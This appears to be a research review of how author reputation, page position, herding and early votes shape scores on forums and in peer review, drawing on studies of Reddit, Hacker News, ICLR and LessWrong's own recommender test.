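The 28% figure may be too low. If the site still showed scores on anonymous comments, those scores came mostly from people who had seen the name, so people who hadn't seen it could still have been influenced by it through herding. Regular readers may also have recognized some commenters by their style.

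Taylor and colleagues report that identity explains 28% to 61% of the variation in votes associated with a commenter's output, reputation and exchange of votes with the viewer. *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media* (Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit, 2024), which reran the analysis, misread the 61% as meaning that names account for over half of the differences in how people vote. In its own table, the whole model explains only about 7% of the variation in upvotes and 4% in downvotes. For commenters who write a lot, the formula behind these percentages also adds two effects that point in opposite directions, so the resulting 38% for upvotes can't be interpreted as a share.

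In the rerun, the figures for votes hardly changed, but the figure for replies fell from 25% to 15%. That drop is why the rerun's overall range, 15% to 60%, looks weaker.

The clearest sign of favouritism was that people returned votes. When a commenter's recent votes on a viewer's comments had all been upvotes, showing the commenter's name raised the chance that the viewer would upvote them by a further 2.5 percentage points, a large increase given the average chance of about 4.3%. The estimate compares the same two people at different times, so the effect can't be explained just by good commenters liking each other's work. But only 8% of pairs had exchanged votes recently, so this affected a small part of the site's voting.

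### One paper under two names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested a much larger difference in reputation. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, his former student, wrote a paper together and submitted it to a finance journal. Smith had more than 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*. The team invited more than 3,000 researchers to review the paper, showing each one only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or neither.

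| Name shown | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua | 65% |

The text was the same, so the 42-point difference in rejection rates between Smith and Inoua came from the names. Compared with showing no name, showing Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 points and showing Inoua's raised it by 17. An unknown author may therefore do better anonymously, because reviewers who see no name can still imagine an experienced author.

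Smith's name also made people more willing to review the paper. Library Learning Space reports that 36% of those who saw his name agreed to review it (the news report gives 38.5%), compared with 29% of those who saw Inoua's. On a forum, these two effects would multiply, because a famous name could bring a post more readers and make each of them more likely to upvote it. The news-site experiment measured only the second effect, since it counted votes per view.

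But the experiment used only one paper, in one field, and few authors differ as much in prominence as a Nobel laureate and a recent student. The 42-point gap is better evidence that names can matter a great deal than of how much they usually matter.

### Blind review at conferences

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) report an experiment they ran at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided reviewers into two equal groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Each paper went to two reviewers from each group. Reviewers who saw names were significantly more likely to recommend accepting papers by famous authors or by people at top universities and companies. The following year, the conference switched entirely to double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names.

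*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) re-examined the statistical test and the design. Apart from the random split, the conference used its ordinary reviewing procedure, in which reviewers bid for the papers they want, so authors' names could have influenced who reviewed a paper as well as what they thought of it. Similarly, forum readers who open a post because of its author may differ from those who open it for its subject.

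The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, switched to double-blind review in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) analysed 5,027 submissions and found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly after the change. Papers that ICLR rejected when reviewers knew the authors' names were later cited more than those it rejected under double-blind review, which suggests that blind reviewers were better at identifying weak work. But the older papers had more time to collect citations, so that conclusion depends on how well the analysis allowed for age.

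Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to ICLR in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, studying more than 18,000 submissions from its 2026 round. Reviewing was officially blind, but many authors had already put their papers online under their names, so reviewers could find out who wrote them. The researchers compared these "open" papers with "blind" ones, which appeared online only after the decisions or not at all. They ranked the authors' institutions in ten tiers and measured how much a paper's rating, from 0 to 10, rose with each tier.

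| Whose institution counts | Rise per tier, blind | Rise per tier, open | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author's | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.306 |
| Most prestigious author's | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.008 |

On the last measure, going from the bottom tier to the top raised the rating by about 0.64 points for open papers and 0.45 for blind ones. Visible names would then account for the 0.19-point difference, or 30% of the advantage for open papers. That is close to the 28% for upvotes on the news site, though the other two measures give only 14% and 21%.

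Zhao and colleagues assume that blind reviewers treat every paper as if its author had average reputation. The effect of showing the name is then

γ × (author's reputation − average reputation)

where γ is the extra rating per unit of visible reputation. The formula is positive for authors above the average and negative for those below it, so showing names takes points from newcomers as well as giving them to famous people. Huber and colleagues found the same pattern, with the anonymous version of the paper between the other two.

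Hiding names made the most difference to papers near the borderline for acceptance and little difference to clear rejections and clear acceptances. LessWrong has no acceptance threshold for karma, but a small bonus from the author's name could similarly decide which of two closely matched posts ranks higher.

This comparison is weaker than a randomized one because authors chose whether to post early. If well-known groups tend to post their best papers early, quality could explain the steeper rise. A software fault also exposed authors' identities in November 2025, while ICLR was still reviewing. Some blind reviewers may therefore have learned the names, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

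The researchers also had five AI models rate 600 of the papers, keeping the text the same but varying the description of the author. Four of the models rated papers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations rather than a little-known one. People may respond differently to these descriptions.

### LessWrong's anti-kibitzer

LessWrong readers have long been able to hide names and scores from their own view. In the site's early days, a user called Marcello wrote a browser script for this and announced it in *Lesswrong anti kibitzer hides comment authors and vote*. (A kibitzer is an onlooker who offers unwanted opinions.) Marcello was responding to worries about information cascades and complaints that high-status users got too many upvotes. The site later added the feature to its preferences page.

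The relaunched LessWrong site did not at first include a feature for hiding authors' names. In *Modesty and diversity*, a user offered replacement scripts and suggested judging a discussion's arguments with the names hidden, then revealing the names and using them to reach a final view. Marcello also wrote a new script that replaces each user's name with a coloured bar, so that readers can still follow a conversation. The script worked as of May 2020, but LessWrong has since moved to a new framework, which may have broken it. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, has the feature built in.

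The only evidence about the tool's effects is a few users' impressions. With names hidden, Marcello mistook other people's comments for Yudkowsky's and found good arguments by people he had dismissed as trolls. After two days, another user said they now decided what to read carefully by skimming the content rather than by the writer's status. These users had installed the tool because they were already worried about bias, so they may not be typical.

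One commenter suggested recording votes with the tool on and off, so that users could measure their own biases. This would work only if the tool switched on at random. Otherwise, people might turn it on when they have time to read carefully and off when they are in a hurry, and that could explain any difference in their votes.

In *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status*, another user proposed hiding author names on all posts for some weeks and comparing the votes with those from ordinary weeks. A reply pointed out that the test would have to account for the number of views. It would also have to account for differences in what people posted. Hiding names from a random half of readers would avoid the second problem, since both halves would see the same posts at the same time.

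### Pseudonymous posts

A pseudonymous post whose author is later identified is a weak natural experiment, because nobody knows how many votes it would have received under the author's usual name. Authors may also use a pseudonym for their riskiest or least finished ideas, which might have done badly anyway. People are also more likely to repeat the story if the result is surprising, such as when readers ignore a famous writer.

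The author's automatic upvote also affects the comparison. It is worth less from a new account, so the pseudonymous post would rank lower even if readers ignored names. A pseudonym can also have a reputation of its own, as Scott Alexander's username Yvain did on LessWrong.

The argument for hiding names often relies on intuition. In *The Forum should consider anonymizing names*, an EA Forum user could easily imagine two equally good posts getting very different responses because of who wrote them, but had no specific examples to hand.

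### When a name is a fair signal

Readers can have good reasons to consider an author's name when judging a post. Many LessWrong posts continue a series or a discussion, and readers may need to know who wrote the earlier parts. One user defended names by arguing that high-status authors on the site usually do write good posts. A name can also make readers more critical. Another user kept names visible because one author made very good points but sometimes skipped over complications that were hard to spot.

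The more carefully someone reads a post, the less the author's name should affect her judgment of it. Suppose 60% of one author's posts are good and 20% of another's. A reader skims a new post by each and likes both, and her impressions from skimming are right 70% of the time. She should think there is a 78% chance that the first author's post is good, but only a 37% chance for the second. If she instead reads closely enough to be right 95% of the time and still likes both, the chances become 97% and 83%.

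An author's name is more useful for deciding what to open than for deciding how to vote. Readers also have more reason to rely on the author's record when judging a long argument about AI risk than when judging a short proof, because even careful readers may struggle to check the argument.

However, a signal that is fair for one reader to use can become unfair when a site adds up everyone's votes. If 100 people each vote partly on the author's track record, the score counts that record 100 times. A later reader who sees both the score and the name then counts it again.

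To distinguish useful information in an author's name from an unearned bonus in votes, LessWrong could randomly hide names from some readers, then ask other people to assess the posts carefully, also without names. Suppose 5% of readers who can't see the names upvote each of two posts, while 8% of those who can see them upvote the first and 4% the second. If the careful assessors think the posts are equally good, the first author received an unearned bonus. If they prefer the first post, readers learned something from the name that a quick reading would have missed, though they may still have given the name too much weight.

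The later assessment has to be blind too, because otherwise an author's reputation could raise both the early votes and the later assessment. It also has to cover more than a few posts, because an author's record reflects the average quality of their work and will be misleading for some posts.

The news site's design would be an inefficient way to collect the early votes. The site hid names on only 5% of comments, and even 12.5 million views gave an imprecise estimate of the average effect. Hiding names on half the comments would give about the same precision with a fifth as many views. LessWrong could limit the inconvenience by hiding names only for the first day or two, when a few votes can most affect a post's position.

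## Records of what voters see, click and read

A post's score doesn't show how many people saw the post, or whether the people who voted had read it. Some sites keep records of both, and researchers have used them to estimate how much of an item's success comes from its place on the page and how often people react to a title alone. Most of this evidence comes from Reddit, Hacker News, Twitter and Facebook, and LessWrong's team has described a little of its own.

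### How much a higher position is worth

On a live site, the items at the top are usually there because people liked them, so click counts at each position mix position bias with merit. In *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, Lerman and Hogg (2014) avoided this by choosing the order themselves. They asked paid online workers to recommend science stories from a list of 100, each with a title, a short description and a link to the full text. Workers couldn't see how many recommendations a story already had, so they couldn't copy each other.

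The analysis covers 1,518 people, who recommended about nine stories each. It leaves out anyone who recommended more than 20, because many of them seemed to click without much thought. In one group, each person saw the stories in a separate random order, and a story at the top got about five times as much attention, measured in votes, as one lower down.

The random order gave every story the same chance of a good position, so the share of this group who recommended a story shows how much people liked it regardless of position. Lerman and Hogg call this share the story's appeal. They then compared appeal with the votes in groups that saw the stories in other orders. They ran two of these orders twice, with separate groups.

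| Order of the list | Correlation between votes and appeal |
|---|---|
| Same fixed order for everyone | 0.36 |
| The fixed order reversed | 0.35 |
| Most recommended first | 0.53 and 0.56 |
| Most recently recommended first | 0.69 and 0.70 |

Sorting by popularity worked better than a fixed list, but the order almost stopped changing after about 50 people, and a good story that was low on the list by then had trouble rising. Sorting by the latest recommendation worked best, because a single vote moved any story to the top. A correlation of 0.7 may be close to the highest possible here, because the measure of appeal is imprecise, based on an average of only about 19 votes per story from the random-order group.

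Popularity sorting also made the winners hard to predict. Among the most appealing quarter of stories, vote counts in the two popularity-sorted groups had a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.81 for the two groups that saw the most recently recommended stories first. MusicLab's results were similarly unpredictable when it both sorted songs and showed download counts, but in Lerman and Hogg's experiment sorting alone was enough.

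However, popularity sorting gave people better stories to read. For most people in those groups, stories in the top fifth for appeal filled at least 40% of the first 20 places. Most people who saw the latest recommendations first got a smaller share, and a random order would give about 20%. Ranking by votes therefore serves a site's current readers well but produces less information about the items it pushes down.

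*Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (Hogg and Lerman, 2014) reports a follow-up experiment in which participants could see the vote counts. The counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did. If LessWrong readers are similar, an early vote helps a post more by moving it up the page than by influencing readers who see the score. But the participants had no reputation on the site and no stake in the subject, and having either could change how people respond to a score.

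People looking for academic papers also favour the top of a list. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) analysed ten million recommendations of related articles to users of a digital library and a reference manager. The system shuffled some lists at random, and whether people clicked depended strongly on an article's rank. These users are probably more like alignment researchers than paid workers are, but choosing a related paper from a short list is a different task from browsing a forum.

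### Separating quality from position on live sites

Outside researchers can't rearrange the pages of Hacker News or Reddit. For *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) instead recorded both sites every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014 and looked for differences in position that had little to do with merit.

On Hacker News, Stoddard selected articles that entered the main list with exactly 3 upvotes, within 30 minutes of submission. Whether an article started on the first page, which holds 30 articles, depended largely on the scores and ages of the others at that moment. Those that started on the first page ended with a median of 35 points, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third. The averages were 57, 20 and 4, so a few articles from the second page did well anyway. The first page still had a large advantage after he adjusted for the day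 and time of submission.

He then estimated the quality of each article, by which he means the relative score it would get if the same number of people saw every article and nobody saw any scores. The method has four steps:

1. For each ten-minute period, record an article's position, age, score and new votes.
2. Assume that the expected number of new votes is exp(p + q + a × age + s × log(score)). Here p is the effect of the position and q is the quality of the article, while a and s measure how much age and the visible score matter. Because the terms are inside an exponential, each one multiplies the expected votes by some factor.
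3. Find the values that best fit all the records, using Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. This can separate p from q because articles move up and down, so each article appears in several positions and each position holds many articles.
4. Keep only the quality factor, exp(q). On Reddit, which has downvotes, multiply it by the share of upvotes minus the share of downvotes.

Suppose an article gets 12 votes in ten minutes at the top of the page and 3 in the same time in tenth place. If nothing else has changed, the top position brings four times as many votes as the tenth. A second article that gets 4 votes in ten minutes in tenth place would then get 16 at the top, so its estimated quality is a third higher than the first article's, even if it never rises above tenth.

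Nobody knows the true quality of articles on Reddit or Hacker News, so Stoddard tested the method on MusicLab. He used only the worlds where people saw a sorted list and download counts to predict each song's downloads in the group that saw neither. The predictions were too low overall but nearly right about the songs' relative popularity. On Reddit and Hacker News, the model explained 52% to 65% of the variation in votes that weren't used to fit it.

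Final scores followed estimated quality fairly closely. The rank correlation between the two was 0.80 on Hacker News and 0.54 to 0.75 on five Reddit forums, compared with 0.57 for MusicLab. Articles of similar quality could end with very different scores, but a mediocre article rarely became one of the most popular, and few excellent ones ended with low scores.

Stoddard expected this relationship to be weaker on Hacker News, where readers can't downvote a poor article off the front page. Poor articles did get more exposure there, since the correlation between quality and estimated views was 0.49, compared with at least 0.70 on Reddit. But the people who saw these articles mostly didn't upvote them.

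These correlations probably make voting look more accurate than it is. The estimates of quality come from the same votes as the scores, so a lucky burst of votes can raise both. In two of the Reddit forums, Stoddard left the visible score out of the model because including it made the estimates for position implausible. The quality estimates for those forums could therefore include the effects of any herding.

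The analysis also leaves out most of the articles that early voters ignored. People submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, and only about 1,500 reached the main list. The median Hacker News article in the data had 21 votes. Votes seem to put articles in a reasonable order once they have an audience, but we can't tell from these results whether the right articles got one. An analysis like this would probably miss an alignment post that drops out of view in its first hours with 4 points.

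On Reddit, people sometimes give an overlooked item a second chance by submitting it again. Stoddard studied 61,110 YouTube videos posted to one Reddit forum in 2012. Among those that became popular there and had more than a million views on YouTube, 41% had failed on their first submission, though some may have been little known at the time. Authors on LessWrong rarely post the same text twice, so an overlooked idea usually needs a new post, a link from a later post or a recommendation to get a second chance.

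### Reacting to a title

Stoddard's measure of quality counts anything that makes people upvote an article, including its title. If voters seldom open the articles they vote on, a ranking could accurately reflect the quality of the titles and still be a poor guide to the articles themselves.

Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, logged what Reddit users did before they voted. Gabielkov, Ramachandran and colleagues (2016), in *Social Clicks*, compared shares of news links on Twitter with clicks on them, and Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed shares on Facebook. The studies' headline figures look similar but measure different things.

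| Site | Sample | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 309 volunteers, August 2015 to July 2016 | Posts that people voted on without first opening the content or comments | 73% of 41,540 |
| Twitter | Links to five news organizations, one month in 2015 | Links that nobody on Twitter clicked | 59% of links |
| Facebook | Links in public posts, 2017 to 2020 | Shares by people who hadn't clicked the link | About 75% of shares |

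Only the Reddit study is about voting. Its volunteers, who answered announcements on Reddit, installed a browser extension that recorded their clicks, page loads and votes on the site. About 31% of those who voted opened the post first for fewer than a fifth of their votes, while 17% did so for at least four fifths. People who voted a lot were no more likely than others to vote without opening the post, so the 73% doesn't seem to come from a few careless frequent voters.

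The volunteers were also about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. Some of that difference comes from the posts' quality, since Reddit had already sorted them by score. The sharp drop in browsing between the 25th and 26th posts, where Reddit's first page ended, is better evidence of position bias, because the 26th post was presumably almost as good as the 25th.

The 73% may overstate how often people voted without knowing what a post said. The extension recorded only what people did on Reddit, in that browser, while logged in, so someone who had already read a story on a newspaper's site or on a phone would count as not having opened it. Some Reddit posts also don't need to be opened, because the title contains the whole joke or piece of news.

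People often misquote the Twitter result as showing that 59% of people share articles without reading them, and Glenski and colleagues repeat this misreading in their introduction. The statistician Thomas Lumley pointed out in *Read me first?* (2018) that the figure refers to links that got no clicks, most of which probably got no retweets either. We can't tell from the data whether the person who first posted such a link had read the story. Unclicked links made up only 15% of shares, and people could have reached the same articles through a search engine or the news site itself.

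The 59% also depends on a correction. Gabielkov and colleagues found their links in a random 1% of tweets, so a link shared once had a 1% chance of appearing, while a link shared 100 times had a 63% chance. To compensate, they counted each link shared once 100 times and each link shared 100 times about 1.6 times. Without this correction, the figure would be 22%. The share counts in the corrected sample closely matched those in a full collection of links to the *New York Times*.

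Shares were a poor measure of readership. The 6% of links with the most shares got only 45% of the clicks, while a similar number of links with the most clicks got about 90%. Links that the news organizations posted from their own accounts had about 60% of the potential audience, but other links got about 61% of the clicks. Karma may likewise be a poor guide to how many people read a post, because a post can be easy to approve of without interesting many people enough to open it.

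On Facebook, the researchers couldn't follow individuals. They worked with what Facebook describes as privacy-protected aggregates, which include the ratio of shares without clicks. The abstract reports an analysis of 35 million posts, but each must represent many shares, since NJIT's news story *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* puts the number of shares without clicks at about 80 billion. According to Penn State, whose researchers led the study, the posts contained links that people had shared extensively. The 75% figure may therefore not hold for links with a small audience, which would include most alignment posts.

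People were more likely to share political links without clicking if the content was extreme or matched their own politics. Forum readers might similarly upvote a post without checking its argument if the title states a conclusion they already hold, such as "Why AI development should slow down". But votes on LessWrong are anonymous, so people have less to gain from voting for show than from sharing a link that their friends will see.

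### What LessWrong's team found

In 2024, LessWrong's team tested the recommendation engine that now fills half of the Enriched list. According to *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, users randomly assigned to early recommendations had a click rate 20–30% higher than the control group's. For example, if the control group clicked on 4% of the posts it saw, the test group would have clicked on about 5%.

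The developer then found that the engine had done this by showing people the most clickbait-like posts, such as one whose title began "If you weren't such an idiot". The engine also kept showing the same posts from the top of its list until the team made it rotate them. The changes, particularly the limits on the age of recommended posts, reduced the click rate, but the developer thought they were obviously right.

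Random assignment makes the test good evidence that the choice of posts changed how often people clicked. Before it, the team had only compared people who chose to switch to the recommendations with people who hadn't, and these groups probably differed in other ways. But the developer doesn't report the number of users or a margin of error, and the judgment that the posts were clickbait is his own, since a post with a provocative title can still be good.

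Votes didn't help the engine separate good posts from clickbait, because they were rare and people seemed to vote on the clickbait-like posts at least as much as on newer ones. The developer gives no figures for this, so it is weaker evidence than the click rates. If it is right, a more provocative title brings a post more readers and loses it few votes, so its karma rises without any change in the argument.

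Opening a post is also different from reading it. The team counted a post as read if someone scrolled as far as the comments, which would include a person who skimmed it in a minute. In a later check, people clicked on about 10% of recommended posts that they had opened but not scrolled to the comments, compared with about 4% of other recommendations. Evidently some people leave a post unfinished and still want to come back to it. Any vote they cast the first time was based only on the part they had read.

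In another LessWrong discussion, an author suspected that a long post had gone unnoticed because it was posted at the wrong time of day. Someone replied that its opening didn't make a clear case for reading it, and that the title and opening paragraphs largely determine how much attention a post gets at first. The reply added that good posts without a strong opening still find readers, but much more slowly and by word of mouth. Another user thought that the time of day and the delay before front-page approval could easily decide whether a post became popular. These are impressions, and they could both be right, since a strong title helps only if people are on the site to see it.

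The recommender test compared different selections of posts and did not isolate the effect of position, so any estimate of position bias on LessWrong has to come from other sites. Some bias is almost certain, because it appeared among paid workers, Reddit users and people looking for academic papers. Its size is harder to guess, because regular readers who check every new title would reduce it and people who glance at the first few rows and leave would increase it.

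Reddit's 73% is even less likely to carry over. Reddit users can vote from a list of titles, whereas a site that puts its vote buttons below the text makes people open a post first. Alignment posts also tend to be long arguments that few people could judge from the title, and some voters will know the subject well. But a long post gives people more reason to stop early, and someone who has read only the introduction may vote for it because the author or conclusion is familiar.

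Even LessWrong's own logs could be misleading about whether people read before voting. A researcher might read a draft that a colleague shared, or a subscriber might read a curated post by email, then open the page for a few seconds to upvote it. In the logs, both would appear to have voted without reading, though they may have read more carefully than most. Such votes are probably more common on LessWrong than on Reddit, because many LessWrong authors and readers know each other.

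The developer also noticed that people vote much less on older posts. He thought this might be because they feel a vote no longer matters, not necessarily because they value the posts less. Gabielkov and colleagues found a similar gap on Twitter, where people did nearly all their sharing within hours but kept clicking on links for days. If LessWrong follows the same pattern, a post's karma mostly records the opinions of its first readers, even when many more people read it later. Recommending old posts would then bring neglected ones new readers without doing much to correct their scores.

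## Forecasting final popularity from the first hours

Researchers can often forecast how popular a story, video or photo will become from its first few hours or days. Their success on several large sites doesn't by itself show that early votes decide the outcome, because merit or audience size could also make early popularity predict final popularity.

### Digg stories and YouTube videos

Szabo and Huberman (2008), in *Predicting the popularity of online content*, studied YouTube and Digg, a site where users voted for links to news stories. They compared each item's early votes or views with its total after 30 days. Some items were about a thousand times as popular as others, so the researchers used logarithms, and they found a simple relationship:

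ln(final total) = ln(early total) + ln(r) + noise

The multiplier r is the same for every item on a site, and the noise term covers whatever makes an item do better or worse than usual. Without the noise, an item's final total would be r times its early total.

On Digg, r was 5.92 one hour after a story reached the front page. If a story had 100 votes then, adding the logarithms of 100 and 5.92 gives 6.38, the logarithm of about 592 votes. Noise of +0.5 in the logarithm would raise the final count to 976, and noise of −0.5 would lower it to 359. Because noise added to the logarithm multiplies the vote count, errors are larger for more popular stories. The possible gains are also larger than the possible losses, so the average outcome is above 592. To forecast the average, Szabo and Huberman multiply by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ were 0.5, the forecast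 would be 671.

To correct for the time of day, the researchers defined an hour as the time users took to cast 5,478 votes on front-page stories, which was the hourly average. A story that reached the front page at noon got about 400 votes in its first two clock hours, compared with 200 at midnight.

A YouTube video with 100 views after seven days would typically have 213 after 30 days. Szabo and Huberman report that forecast error fell to 10% after about two hours on Digg and ten days on YouTube. Their charts show the square of the relative error, and if the 10% is also a squared error, a typical forecast was off by about 32%.

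Digg stories were mostly news, and people largely stopped voting on them after about a day. YouTube viewers mostly found videos through search, so views kept coming in at an irregular rate. After a week, a typical video had 47% of its 30-day views, while a Digg story had only 17% of its votes after an hour. The Digg forecast was still better, with a correlation of 0.90 on the logarithmic scale compared with 0.77 for YouTube, because Digg stories grew more uniformly. LessWrong's list of new posts resembles Digg, but curation and recommendations can bring a post new readers much later, as search does on YouTube.

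The Digg results leave out many of the cases that matter most for lock-in. The researchers studied only the 7% of submissions that reached the front page. They also excluded about 11% of front-page stories, which got most of their votes in the first hour and then stalled. They identified these stories partly by their final totals, which a forecaster wouldn't yet know.

LessWrong also has far fewer voters than Digg had, so chance has a larger effect on early vote counts. A post that would average 5 votes in its first two hours will get 2 or fewer about one time in eight, and 8 or more about as often. The formula's forecast from 8 votes would be four times its forecast from 2. For a story that averages 400 votes, chance would rarely change the count by more than 10%.

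### Predicting whether a photo's shares will double

Most photos on Facebook get few shares, so someone who always predicts a small total will usually be right. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, instead predicted whether a photo with at least k reshares would reach the median final total for such photos, a question with even odds. The proportion of these photos that reached x reshares was about k/x, so the median was about 2k, and the question was the same as asking whether a photo's reshares would double.

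After the first five reshares, the model was right for 79.5% of about 150,000 photos. It was right 78% of the time using only the timing of the reshares, and 56% using only the photo and its caption. Forecasts were more accurate for photos that already had 25 reshares than for those with five.

Cheng and colleagues then compared separate uploads of the same photo, which often differed greatly in success. Given the early records of ten uploads, the model picked the most successful one 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. The photo was the same, so its quality can't explain the differences. But some uploaders had many more followers than others, which could produce both a fast start and a high total without early shares causing later ones.

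Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Predictability of Popularity*, tested how much such forecasts depend on speed. They used records of songs, photos, books and links from four sites, and predicted which items with at least five likes or shares would end up in the top half by popularity. Using only the time an item took to get its fifth, they were right more than 70% of the time on every site. They then compared only items that had exactly five after the same length of time, such as one day for photos and 15 days for books. Accuracy fell below 65%, even when they used all their data on the early users and their social networks.

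These models therefore succeed mostly because items that gain popularity quickly at first tend to end up more popular. Shulman and colleagues point out that this pattern is consistent with both quality and cumulative advantage.

Who votes first may also matter. *Using Stochastic Models to Describe and Predict Social Dynamics of Web Users* (2010) describes earlier work on Digg in which stories with more early votes from the submitter's fans ended up less popular. On LessWrong, ten early upvotes from an author's colleagues might be a weaker sign of wide appeal than ten from strangers. However, Shulman and colleagues found that 12 of their 25 measures were associated with higher popularity on some sites and lower on others, so the Digg result may not hold on LessWrong.

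### Forecasts before release

Early votes arrive only after a post is published, so they can't help its author decide what to write. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) tried to forecast how many retweets a link would get, using only what was known before someone tweeted it. The paper measured success with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains.

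Their data covered 852 million tweets. Information about the linked content explained less than 5% of the variation, and basic information about the user, such as follower count, explained almost 20%. Adding the user's past success raised this to 42%, or 48% for tweets with complete information. Past success alone explained almost as much as all of this information combined.

These figures don't separate merit from luck. The researchers knew a link's topic and website but not whether the article was well argued, so some of the unexplained variation could be due to quality. A user's past success reflects both the size of their audience and how good their tweets are. On LessWrong, an author's past karma would probably be a good predictor for the same reasons.

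Martin and colleagues also simulated tweets spreading through a network to test how well a perfectly informed forecaster could predict their reach. When all tweets were equally contagious, the forecaster could explain about 93% of the variation. When contagiousness varied by 15% between tweets, that fell to 60%, even though the forecaster knew the exact value for each tweet. This is probably because more contagious tweets spread further and their totals vary more. Someone who knew exactly how appealing a post was might therefore still be unable to forecast its score closely.

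Dubach (2026), in *Social Media Success Prediction*, used a model to forecast the success of Hacker News posts from their titles alone. The model scored a successful post above an unsuccessful one 68.5% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but much of a post's success evidently depends on things other than its title.

### Recent work on Hacker News and Reddit

Dubach also tracked every item on Hacker News for 27 days in December 2025. He posted a summary, which is available on frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News. A post's points per hour in its first two hours had a rank correlation of 0.82 with its final score. He concludes that a post's "fate is sealed in 2 hours", but part of the correlation is automatic because the final score includes the early points.

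But his other main finding was that high-scoring posts did not gain points faster than low-scoring ones (the correlation was −0.04). He takes this as evidence that the site's penalty for age prevents cumulative advantage. If he is right, Hacker News shows that forecasts can be accurate without lock-in. However, high-scoring posts are usually older, and the site moves older posts down the page, so a correlation near zero could hide an advantage among posts of the same age. The results come from a preprint and need checking by others.

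*Launch-Day Diffusion* (2025) reports that an AI tool's Hacker News score was the strongest predictor of how many stars (a kind of bookmark) it later received on the software site GitHub. The paper attributes this to the visibility a popular post brings. That is plausible, but a more useful tool would also tend to get more points and more stars.

Early signals predict popularity better for some material than for others. *From Veracity to Diffusion* (2025) tried to identify the 5% of news items that would spread most on Twitter. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using the first ten tweets instead of only the first raised the forecast score for real news from 0.685 to 0.907. For fake news, the score fell from 0.661 to 0.537, though chance may explain the fall because so few items are in the top 5%.

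Research on Reddit has also moved towards combining a post's content with outside information. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) adds data on current public interests, because outside events often cause bursts of activity. A LessWrong post about an AI model released that morning could get many early votes and a high final score because of the news, even if the early votes had no effect on later ones.

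### Why accurate forecasts don't prove lock-in

These three invented posts show how the same forecast can fit different causes.

| Post | Upvotes per 100 readers | Readers in first 6 hours | Score after 6 hours | Later readers | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 200 | 20 | 800 | 100 |
| Lucky | 5 | 400 | 20 | 1,600 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 200 | 10 | 800 | 50 |

For all three posts, the final score is exactly five times the six-hour score. The good post earned its score because readers liked it more. The lucky post was no better than the ordinary one but had twice as many readers, perhaps because a popular newsletter linked to it. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell the good post from the lucky one.

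We also can't tell from the table why the lucky post kept its larger audience. The newsletter may have continued to send readers, in which case the early votes had no effect. Or the site may have ranked the post higher because of those votes, which would be cumulative advantage.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by adding 10 points to the ordinary post after six hours, bringing it to 20 like the others. If early votes have no effect, the post gains another 40 and finishes on 60. If the higher score doubles its later audience, it gains another 80 and finishes on 100. The forecasting rule predicts 100 in both cases, because it describes only posts whose scores nobody has altered. The experiments on Reddit and the news site tested the effect of altering scores by adding votes at random.

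When researchers can't add votes themselves, they can use chance differences in timing, as Stoddard did on Hacker News. Suppose new posts that happen to appear when few strong posts are on the list average 15 points after six hours and 45 after a month, while posts that face more competition average 10 and 35. The gap grows from 5 points to 10, so each extra early point seems to have brought one more later. This estimate would be too high if the competition stayed weak for days, because the first group would then have gained more readers even without the early votes.

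The hour of posting is a less reliable source of chance variation, because experienced authors may post their best work at good times. Even a convincing estimate would show only cumulative advantage. Researchers would also need a later judgment of the posts' merit to show lock-in.

### The data a LessWrong study would need

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of how scores on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum change in the hours and days after posting. *history of lesswrong some data graphics* charts activity and karma by calendar date, and Gwern's experiment recorded each post's karma only once, after 30 days, which is not enough to show how it grew. Dubach had the same problem in *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*. He couldn't use a 22-gigabyte archive of Hacker News to study early growth because it held no record of changes over time.

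A forum study would need four kinds of records:

| Record | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Time, direction and weight of each vote | Separating many small votes from a few heavy ones, and early votes from late ones |
| Number of people who saw the title and number who opened the post | Separating a larger audience from a more favourable one |
| Position on each list over time, with dates of curation and promotion to the Alignment Forum | Measuring how votes change visibility, and how visibility changes votes |
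| Author, and the author's karma and followers at the time | Allowing for reputation, an existing audience and the automatic first vote |

Solipsys' *Tracking An Item On Hacker News* presents some of these records for one item, which got about 15,500 page views. A line fitted to the data implies one page view about every 1.8 seconds in first place and every 4 seconds in 30th. Because the data cover only one item, the estimate can't separate the effect of position from the effect of changes in the number of people online.

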